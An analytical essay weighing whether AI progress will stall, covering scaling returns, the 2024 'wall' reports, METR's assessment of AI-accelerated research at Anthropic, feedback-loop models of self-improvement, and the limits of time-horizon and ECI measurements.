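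In late 2024, soon after OpenAI released o1, a freelance journalist raised the problem of cost in the Obsolete Newsletter, which covers the politics and economics of AI. OpenAI had published a chart on which o1's scores rose steadily with thinking time, but each equal gain required multiplying the compute, and OpenAI left the actual amounts off the axis. The journalist thought it increasingly likely that the first systems able to do advanced scientific research would cost more than human researchers.

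Falling prices counteract this. According to the same article, the cost of inference fell almost a thousandfold in less than two years. Companies can therefore buy nearly a thousand times more inference for the same money, which is, by Ord's figures, about the increase needed for a GPT-sized gain. Prices may not keep falling this fast, but inference scaling becomes unaffordable only if the number of tokens models need grows faster than the price per token falls.

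The returns also vary widely between tasks. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, reportedly told a conference in 2024 that letting a poker program search for 20 seconds helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. That is a far better return than the ratio Ord uses. But poker has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a longer search probably helps less on tasks where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones.

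Ord's ratios make it possible to work out how long each kind of scaling would take to produce one more GPT-sized gain, if nothing else improved:

| Where the compute goes | Increase needed | Time at 5× a year | Time at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100× | 2.9 years | 5.0 years |
| Inference, per answer | 1,000× | 4.3 years | 7.5 years |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000× | 8.6 years | 15.1 years |

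These times are too long as forecasts, because algorithms also improve and a company can scale all three at once. But they show why it matters where the next increase in compute goes. If Ord is right, a company that already uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining should gain much more from adding compute to pretraining than to reinforcement learning.

Ord concludes that his findings lengthen timelines, because compute will contribute less to progress than many people had expected. A year later there was no sign of a slowdown, and METR found time horizons growing about twice as fast as before. This is evidence against the view that poor returns to reinforcement learning would slow progress quickly. Ord's account of where the gains came from could still be right, since longer thinking could have produced many of them.

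### The wall reports of late 2024

Marcus coined the phrase "deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022 and argued in April 2024 that language models were reaching diminishing returns. In November 2024, people who had built these models began to report something similar.

The Obsolete Newsletter collected the main reports that gains from scaling were slowing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the most influential advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Three unnamed sources told Reuters that leading labs had run into delays and disappointing results while trying to outperform GPT-4. The Information, a technology news site, reported that employees who used OpenAI's unreleased model Orion found a far smaller improvement than GPT-4 had made over GPT-3. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that Orion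 would likely be significantly better than the company's last flagship. Orion was better with language but perhaps no better at coding, and it might cost more to run. Employees and researchers blamed a shortage of good data, and said that training on text written by older models made the new one resemble them.

Sutskever had left to found a company with much less money than its rivals, so he stood to gain if investors came to think scale mattered less. Executives at the big companies had the opposite incentive. Still, the reports about Orion were specific, and later events confirmed them.

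The reports were about pretraining, but some sceptics took them as proof that deep learning as a whole had hit a wall. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, argued at the time in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* that pretraining was only one stage of development and that later stages were still producing gains. CFG compared the industry to carmaking about fifteen years earlier, when combustion engines were improving more slowly and the first hybrids and electric cars were arriving. But it also thought that the future rate of progress would become more uncertain if companies had to find new ways to turn compute into ability.

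Three leading companies shifted their effort from pretraining to fine-tuning and multi-step inference, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that benchmark scores in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics then rose quickly during 2025, although it also questions how reliable the benchmarks are. The Obsolete Newsletter predicted in June 2024 that AI investment would collapse if scaling reached a real limit, but investment grew enormously instead.

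### The reception of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. You believes that OpenAI itself thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and saw this as "a big disaster". GPT-5 then came out with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which made the case that scaling was over seem even stronger.

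But GPT-4.5 had prompted many of the 2024 reports, so its release confirmed them rather than adding a second, independent failure. It had also improved about as much as scaling laws predicted for ten times the compute. It disappointed people who expected a full generation's improvement from half a generation's increase in compute. The comparison with Claude is stronger evidence that pretraining had become an inefficient way to improve some abilities, because Claude, a smaller model with better post-training, was better at coding, a skill customers would pay for.

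After GPT-4.5, OpenAI focused on reasoning models. It could have waited another year to build a larger GPT-5, but it was under pressure to release something better by the summer, and a reasoning model could be ready in time. Transformer therefore describes this as a pause in pretraining growth caused by scarce chips and cheaper alternatives.

### The AI100 report

The AI100 report of November 2026 is stronger evidence than a disappointing product launch. A panel of 12 experts, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, reviewed five years of AI across science, the economy and society. The panel included the well-known AI researchers Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker.

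The panel credits scaling with the period's main advances. In a takeaway that Winter (2026) reproduces in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream*, it concludes that constraints on data and compute are "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute." According to Constantin, the panel thinks progress will now come from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

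This is weaker evidence of a coming stall than it sounds. Scarce inputs don't show that each unit of compute has become less effective, and the panel names a replacement for the old approach. Smith also lists the panel's finding that AI is already transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, all fields people had believed to be beyond its reach.

The panel wrote, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it." Later that month, METR published its estimate that time horizons were growing faster. Three weeks is too short to settle a forecast about the next phase of AI, but capability was not levelling off when the report appeared.

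Wooldridge was due to present the report at Stanford on 18 November. According to the announcement, Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), he would revisit the 2021 panel's predictions and ask why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go. Their mistake is a reason to distrust experts' judgment about the limits of scaling, but the next surprise may not be in the same direction.

The panel's forecast also conflicts with You's. If he is right that much larger pretraining runs will return in 2027, models will get bigger again, and the move to smaller ones that the panel describes will have been temporary. If companies instead use their new data centres almost entirely for reinforcement learning and inference, that will be good evidence for the panel's forecast.

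### Will another method arrive in time?

When pretraining disappointed, reasoning models took over, and before that the transformer had replaced the LSTM. These episodes are a good reason not to treat the next disappointing model as the end of progress, but they are weak evidence for some people's conclusion that a new method always arrives. For someone who starts with no idea of the odds, Laplace's rule of succession roughly estimates the chance of another success after *s* successes in *n* attempts as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One success in one attempt gives a two in three chance that the next attempt succeeds, and even three out of three gives only four in five.

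The rule doesn't account for how hard people are searching for a new method. AI companies now have far more money and researchers than they had when the transformer was new, which improves the odds of finding one. But a replacement also has to come soon enough. OpenAI had released o1 two months before the November 2024 reports that scaling had hit a wall, so the new method was already working when people declared the old one exhausted. If it had taken five more years, AI might have stalled in the meantime.

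Others conclude the opposite, that the field found a new source of progress once and may not find another. The best support for this view is Ord's analysis. A company can raise reinforcement learning from almost nothing to a large part of its budget only once. If most of that increase has already happened, the boost of 2025 and 2026 will not recur.

But this lesson assumes that pretraining had failed, which the evidence doesn't show. Companies stopped scaling it up when chips were scarce and a cheaper alternative was available. They may be able to resume from 2027 with much larger data centres, and they can keep increasing inference compute as tokens get cheaper. Progress could therefore continue for several years without any new method.

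The risk of a stall is greater later in the decade, when growth in compute is likely to slow as well. A GPT-sized step in pretraining would then take about five years instead of three, just as the easy early gains from reinforcement learning ran out. Unless algorithms improved faster to compensate, progress could stall even if every scaling law still held.

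## Whether AI systems doing AI research could make up for slower scaling

Slower growth in compute would not have to slow AI progress if developers improved algorithms faster. Training compute has been growing about 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3×, for combined growth of about 15× a year. If compute growth fell to 2.5× a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 6× a year to keep the same pace. If compute stopped growing, efficiency would have to grow 15× a year. Hiring more people would probably not speed up algorithmic progress that much, but AI companies already use their own models for a growing share of their research.

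### The loop and where it can break

A capable model can write the code for an experiment, run it and interpret the results, which gives an AI company more research labour. The extra labour speeds up research, which leads to a more capable model that can do more of the next round's work. If each of these effects is strong enough, AI keeps improving without extra chips.

More research labour may not produce more progress, because experiments need compute. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, explain that before the final training run for a named model, companies spend compute on testing ideas at various scales, generating synthetic data and training models they never release. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs. If AI gave a company ten times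 as many ideas but no more chips, the company could test only the most promising tenth, or give each test a tenth of the compute. Whitfill and colleagues build an extreme form of this limit into their model.

Smaller tests also miss methods that work only at larger scale. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that reduces the memory a language model needs. Researchers first tried it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and its benefits became clear only as models grew. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this could mean:

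$$C = \min(A,T)\cdot T$$

Here $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Better algorithms raise $C$ as long as $A$ is smaller than $T$. Once $A$ reaches $T$, they add nothing until the company trains a larger model, however many ideas its AI produces. The real limit is probably less strict. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to build large models, and if compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other methods.

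Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a company that doubles its pace needs its research labour to keep growing faster than before to maintain that pace.

AI labour also needs chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A chip shortage would limit how many AI researchers a company can run, although more efficient models would get more work out of the same chips.

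### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until late 2026, most public evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research came from AI companies' own staff. Anthropic's engineers estimated that its Mythos Preview model had made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers this very unlikely if it means that AI was as useful as making every employee work four times as fast. Anthropic's engineers were also producing eight times as many lines of code per day, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

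Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

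METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its public estimate was a 1.9× speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5× to 2.8×) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent gain look too large. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of public models, which also point to faster progress.

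METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR understood AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might. METR also found no bottleneck in compute, data or anything else that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

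Outsiders can't check the most important evidence on whether AI systems doing AI research could make up for slower scaling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most for whether AI labour can replace compute. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

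There is still some reason to trust METR's judgment, because it has been willing to criticise Anthropic. It criticised the redactions in public and found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. But these criticisms don't make the 2× estimate more precise, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3× or 3×.

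### How much of the speed-up came from AI labour

If AI doubled Anthropic's overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. Since growth in training compute hadn't sped up, algorithms had to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra concludes that labour would have to rise roughly tenfold.

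Anthropic's staff informally report about 12×, which fits, but engineers' estimates of their own productivity are weak evidence. The answer also depends heavily on the assumptions. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) published a guess that speeding up researchers 3.5× would be enough to double overall research progress.

A small experiment gives firmer evidence that better models supply more labour. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8×. The pilot covered one task with a clear measure of success, and it can't show how much AI speeds up researchers overall because no participants worked without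 it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much credit AI deserves. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute for training runs, but Anthropic may also have increased its compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that it had every reason to, because researchers who produce more ideas can make good use of more chips to test them. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

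$$(\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

If Anthropic increased both by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of their combined effect. Multiplying that share by the 80% that METR credited to AI would attribute 44% of the acceleration to AI labour.

Tadepalli infers the increase from Anthropic's incentives rather than from data on its spending, so it may not have happened on that scale. But if he is right, the doubling shows what AI labour can do with more experimental compute, and is much weaker evidence that AI labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

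### Davidson's stage-by-stage reading

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), a researcher at Forethought, considers METR's findings strong evidence for expecting AI to automate AI research sooner, and moderate evidence for expecting progress to keep accelerating once it does. He reaches the second judgment by asking what the findings imply about each link in the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

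He now thinks capability increases research labour much more strongly than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the index brought a large increase in labour. He changed his mind less about whether labour produces progress when compute is limited. A doubling without a compute bottleneck rules out the view, which he attributes to some economists, that extra labour achieves almost nothing unless compute grows faster too. But compute could still become a bottleneck later, which he always thought more plausible, or progress could depend on methods that need larger models. He also thinks research effort yields slightly more capability than he had believed, since some recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, came easily.

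His second judgment assumes that labour growth had accelerated and compute growth had not. If Anthropic also put much more compute into experiments, even the strong bottleneck view could still be right. Davidson thinks the question "still could go either way", but that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if that progress didn't keep accelerating.

### When progress speeds up and when it fades

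Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, work out how strong the loop has to be. They use elasticities. An elasticity of 0.5, for example, means that a 1% increase in an input raises the output by 0.5%. With human labour and compute held fixed, progress speeds up by itself if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}+\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The first term measures how existing algorithms ($A$) affect the rate at which researchers find new improvements ($\dot{A}$). It is small if ideas quickly get harder to find. The second term, which represents the AI loop, is the effect of better algorithms on capability ($C$) multiplied by the effect of greater capability on the rate of improvement. If the sum is above 1, each gain makes the next come faster. At exactly 1, algorithms improve at a steady percentage rate. Below 1, they still improve, but the growth rate falls. In most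 industries the first term alone is well below 1, so whether the sum reaches 1 depends on the loop.

To compare this with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a product of three quantities. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so the return to research is about 1. Data on past models suggest that multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the ECI. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%.

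The actual gain per point seems to have been lower than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. If Anthropic's staff really had become four times as productive since then, each point would have added about 9%, whereas 15% a point would have raised research effort about ninefold. Cotra's later estimate of 10× looks high enough, but it covers only labour. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, as she assumes, ten times the labour raises research effort only about threefold.

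This calculation can't rule out a self-sustaining loop, because small changes to it reverse the answer. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing 10× a year. With that estimate, if research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% per index point, so 9% would be enough. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten, and that much of this progress may come from better data. The benefit of each index point has also been rising, so an average since early 2025 understates its current value.

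Even a feedback loop above the threshold might produce only a short burst of progress. If the code that runs a model already achieves half of the hardware's peak performance, AI can at most double that performance. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI may speed up progress in narrow skills, such as optimising code, before broader ones. METR's finding fits this pattern because it concerns well-specified tasks. A company's models could get much better at coding every few months while their judgment in open-ended work improved slowly, and transformative AI probably requires both coding skill and judgment.

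### Naam's case for diminishing returns

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam reached a more sceptical conclusion with the same kind of model. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies. But he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

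Comparing 9% with 15% implies a much smaller shortfall, less than a factor of two. A lower estimate of AI's benefit could explain most of the difference. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over 16 index points, that is a gain of 2–4% per point, which would make the loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak.

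One objection to Naam's argument about resources is that it depends on how progress is measured. Each point on the ECI takes about 17% more effective compute, and ten points take nearly five times as much, so on a chart with linear axes the index flattens as compute grows. But a point has no fixed value, and time horizons have kept doubling as the index has risen steadily. The flattening may therefore reflect only the choice of measure, as with Fogelson and colleagues' two software engineers.

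The objection doesn't affect the estimate that the loop is 5–10 times too weak because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, changing the scale used to measure capability leaves the strength of the whole loop unchanged. If someone counted in half-points, each half-point would take less compute to gain but would also add less to research. Naam's estimate depends on his data, and he published it in September 2026, six weeks before METR's assessment. He wrote that there were no signs of acceleration, which METR's evidence now contradicts for Anthropic and, less clearly, for the field as a whole.

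### What this does to premise 2

The loop can prevent a stall without sustaining itself if it replaces enough of the progress lost to slower compute growth. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled while its training compute grew no faster, the increase is as large as the entire earlier rate. Its training runs could then stop growing and its models would still improve at least as fast as they did before October 2025. With the lower estimate of 1.4×, they would improve at about 80% of the earlier rate.

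Both results assume that experimental compute keeps growing as before and that new methods work without larger training runs. The first assumption is reasonable if the obstacle is the cost or construction time of a single very large run. It fails if investors cut funding, because the company would have fewer new chips for training, experiments and AI researchers. Using AI systems to do research therefore offers much better protection against a limit on the size of training runs than against a financial crash. A general slowdown in chip supply from about 2028 falls between the two, and by then AI may be doing far more of the research than it did in 2026.

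Premise 2 still holds, since it requires only that a stall be possible. But a forecast of slower compute growth is no longer enough to show that a stall is likely. Anyone who expects a stall also has to explain why AI systems doing research won't make up for the slower growth. The best available reasons are a shortage of compute for experiments and a dependence on larger models. There is little public evidence on either, partly because Anthropic redacted what METR learned about bottlenecks.

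## What measurements would show a stall

A stall would show up as much slower improvement in measured AI capability. People debating whether AI has hit a wall mostly cite two measures, METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both rose quickly in 2026, but both are harder to interpret than they look on a chart.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon METR had measured, 4 hours and 50 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's designers, uses this figure as its example. The figure refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long the model can work, and the model still fails at some shorter tasks.

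METR first has people with the right expertise attempt each task, and takes the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. If nobody succeeds, METR estimates the length. In January, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take people eight hours or more.

Each model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\alpha}}$$

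Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the model has a 50% chance of success. If $h$ is four hours and $\alpha$ is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task. METR then plots the leading models' horizons against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

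The same curve also gives an 80% time horizon, which is one hour in this example. Many users care more about this number because a tool that fails half the time needs constant checking. But in a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, so a model that gets better at hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) describes how editing the data to turn all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks into successes lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter, because the curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

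### The November 2026 update

METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from seven months in March 2025 to about 3.6 months in its update of 20 November 2026. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Kinniment and colleagues reported a best horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, up from about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

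An independent check published nine days later supports the doubling time more than the horizons themselves. METR treats the time humans take on each task as exact, although the figure may come from only a few people and leaves out failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for these uncertainties and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could really be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

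The doubling time is more robust because many errors affect all the horizons equally. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would change the doubling time. If it did, they would have finished those tasks faster than the people who did the easier ones would have, so METR would have understated the length of the longest tasks and therefore the recent growth in horizons.

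The straight line also depends on how difficulty rises with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Between two and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer were barely harder for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires, although both are tenfold increases. This probably made some earlier progress look faster than it was, but it can't explain the growth since March 2025, because the best horizon had already passed that range by then.

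The longest horizons are the least certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model succeeded at so many tasks that few were left to show where it would start to fail. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. Longer tasks help, but preparing them takes many hours of expert work. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

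### Has growth already slowed?

The best guess in *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, was that the fast growth would start to slow that year and that doubling times would return to seven months in 2027. Like the researchers at Epoch AI, its author thought companies probably couldn't keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly for much more than another year. Growth could instead speed up if models became useful enough to AI researchers.

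So far, the published trend hasn't slowed. The post estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025, and METR's November figure was 3.6. But a single line fitted to a whole period can hide a recent slowdown. Suppose horizons double every three months for a year and a half, then every seven months for the next half-year. A line fitted to monthly readings over the full two years gives a doubling time of about 3.3 months, even though the current doubling time is seven months.

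The individual horizons don't establish how quickly horizons are doubling. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, nine months of growth would lead to almost 70 hours if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, or about 30 if it doubled every seven. METR's 27 hours seems to fit the slower rate. It is also close to the 24 hours that Cotra forecast in January for the end of the year, though by March she thought that forecast much too conservative. But METR got the 27 hours from harder tasks, and if Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its confidence interval, the faster rate would also lead to about 30 hours.

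Readers of the early-2026 post thought growth in the 80% horizon had already slowed to its earlier rate after OpenAI's o3 model. According to Lewis, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was more than double Opus 4.5's, while its 80% horizon was only about 40% longer. Models may have been getting better at long tasks without getting much more reliable, but METR's curve can also produce such a gap by itself.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth models to the January version of METR's data. The models fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. The predicted slowdown has not appeared in METR's headline figure, but the data can't rule out one that began in mid-2026, and the prediction also covers 2027.

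### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI offers a second reading. It combines about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, but most models have taken only a minority of the tests, so a simple average would favour models that skipped the hard ones. Epoch AI instead assumes that a score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

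$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If $\alpha_b$ is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% is one unit below, so the first is three units more capable. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. This lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks. The size of a unit is arbitrary. Epoch AI first put GPT-5's capability at 2.7 and, after changing the scale, now puts it at 150.

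In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, its newsletter reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, breaking GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes about four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record about a week later. A stall would show up as scores below the earlier trend, but Epoch AI said Fable 5.2's score was above it.

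A single high or low score is still weak evidence about the rate of progress. METR relied on a version of this index when it assessed that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with other trend lines and found that a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits quite well. Part of the apparent acceleration may therefore be a one-off gain. One disappointing model could likewise lower the trend for a few months without any lasting change in the rate.

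### Why the scale matters

AI improves in a nearly straight line on Epoch AI's chart and exponentially on METR's. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, and that neither axis measures capability in equal units. Degrees Celsius are equal units, since the increase from 10°C to 20°C is the same as from 20°C to 30°C, but exam marks are not. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but not 50% better, and going from 8 to 9 may take much more learning than going from 4 to 5.

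The ECI doesn't solve this problem, because its units come from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose. Other curves can fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. Epoch AI also applies the same shape to every benchmark, so on any given benchmark, a rise from 22% to 37% counts as the same gain as a rise from 88% to 95%. Without that assumption, the data can rank the models but not show how far apart they are.

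Time horizons have natural units, but those units measure how long tasks take people. Lewis found that a model's horizon doubles each time it completes about six percentage points more of METR's tasks. If the best model completes 40% of them one year, 50% the next and 60% the year after, the same results show steady progress in the score and a time horizon that more than triples every year.

Lewis thinks the exponential may come largely from how people work. A somewhat harder problem can take a person many times longer. Someone who needs weeks with a textbook to answer a question that a doctoral student answers in an hour is not hundreds of times worse at maths. Treating hours as units of capability also produces strange results. Opus 4.5's horizon was 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's was 719, so that one step would be larger than all the progress that led to Opus 4.5.

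The same objection applies to claims that progress has stalled, because a benchmark trend can change even if models improve steadily. Scores on an old benchmark flatten as they approach 100%, and a new benchmark can change the slope. Steady progress could also appear to speed up as models reach newer or longer tests. This may explain why METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) both seem to accelerate in 2024, which many people take as independent confirmation of a speedup. For the ECI, developers released many new reasoning benchmarks around that time, and those benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's tasks jump in length, since roughly the easiest quarter are very short actions and most of the rest are longer projects.

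Lewis calls this explanation "far from conclusive". It fits Epoch AI's finding of no acceleration on WeirdML, a single benchmark without such a join. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

### What survives the objection

Changing the scale used to measure progress mostly preserves the ranking of models. If newer models stopped outscoring older ones on tests that still had room for higher scores, rescaling would not make that look like progress, so a complete halt would be visible on almost any measure. A partial stall is harder to establish, because progress at half its earlier speed on one scale may be at three-quarters or a quarter on another. The best evidence would be several differently built measures slowing at the same time while the tests stayed the same.

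METR's trend is also still meaningful as a description of performance on METR's tasks. Someone can predict that by a certain date models will complete month-long software projects half the time, and METR can check this without deciding how much more capable such a model is. The scale becomes a problem when people treat the time horizon as a measure of general intelligence, or assume that a particular horizon means AI can replace researchers.

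Some results are in real units, so they need no capability scale. One example is the hours that people saved by using a newer model in METR's pilot. Lewis also suggests that money may be the least bad measure. Customers' payments show what a model is worth to them, but also depend on prices, competition and how quickly organisations adopt new tools.

### Checkable and open-ended work

Most of the evidence for fast AI progress comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Even so, people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures but warned that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can most easily use reinforcement learning. This method is much harder to use when success is vaguely defined or takes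 months to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these results show that models perform worse on open-ended tasks, but not that their progress on them has stopped.

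Epoch AI found a similar gap in ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models' 80% time horizons are far shorter on the companies' own work than he estimates from their ECI scores. His estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His numbers imply that the companies' models succeeded 80% of the time only on work that would take a person roughly 10 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

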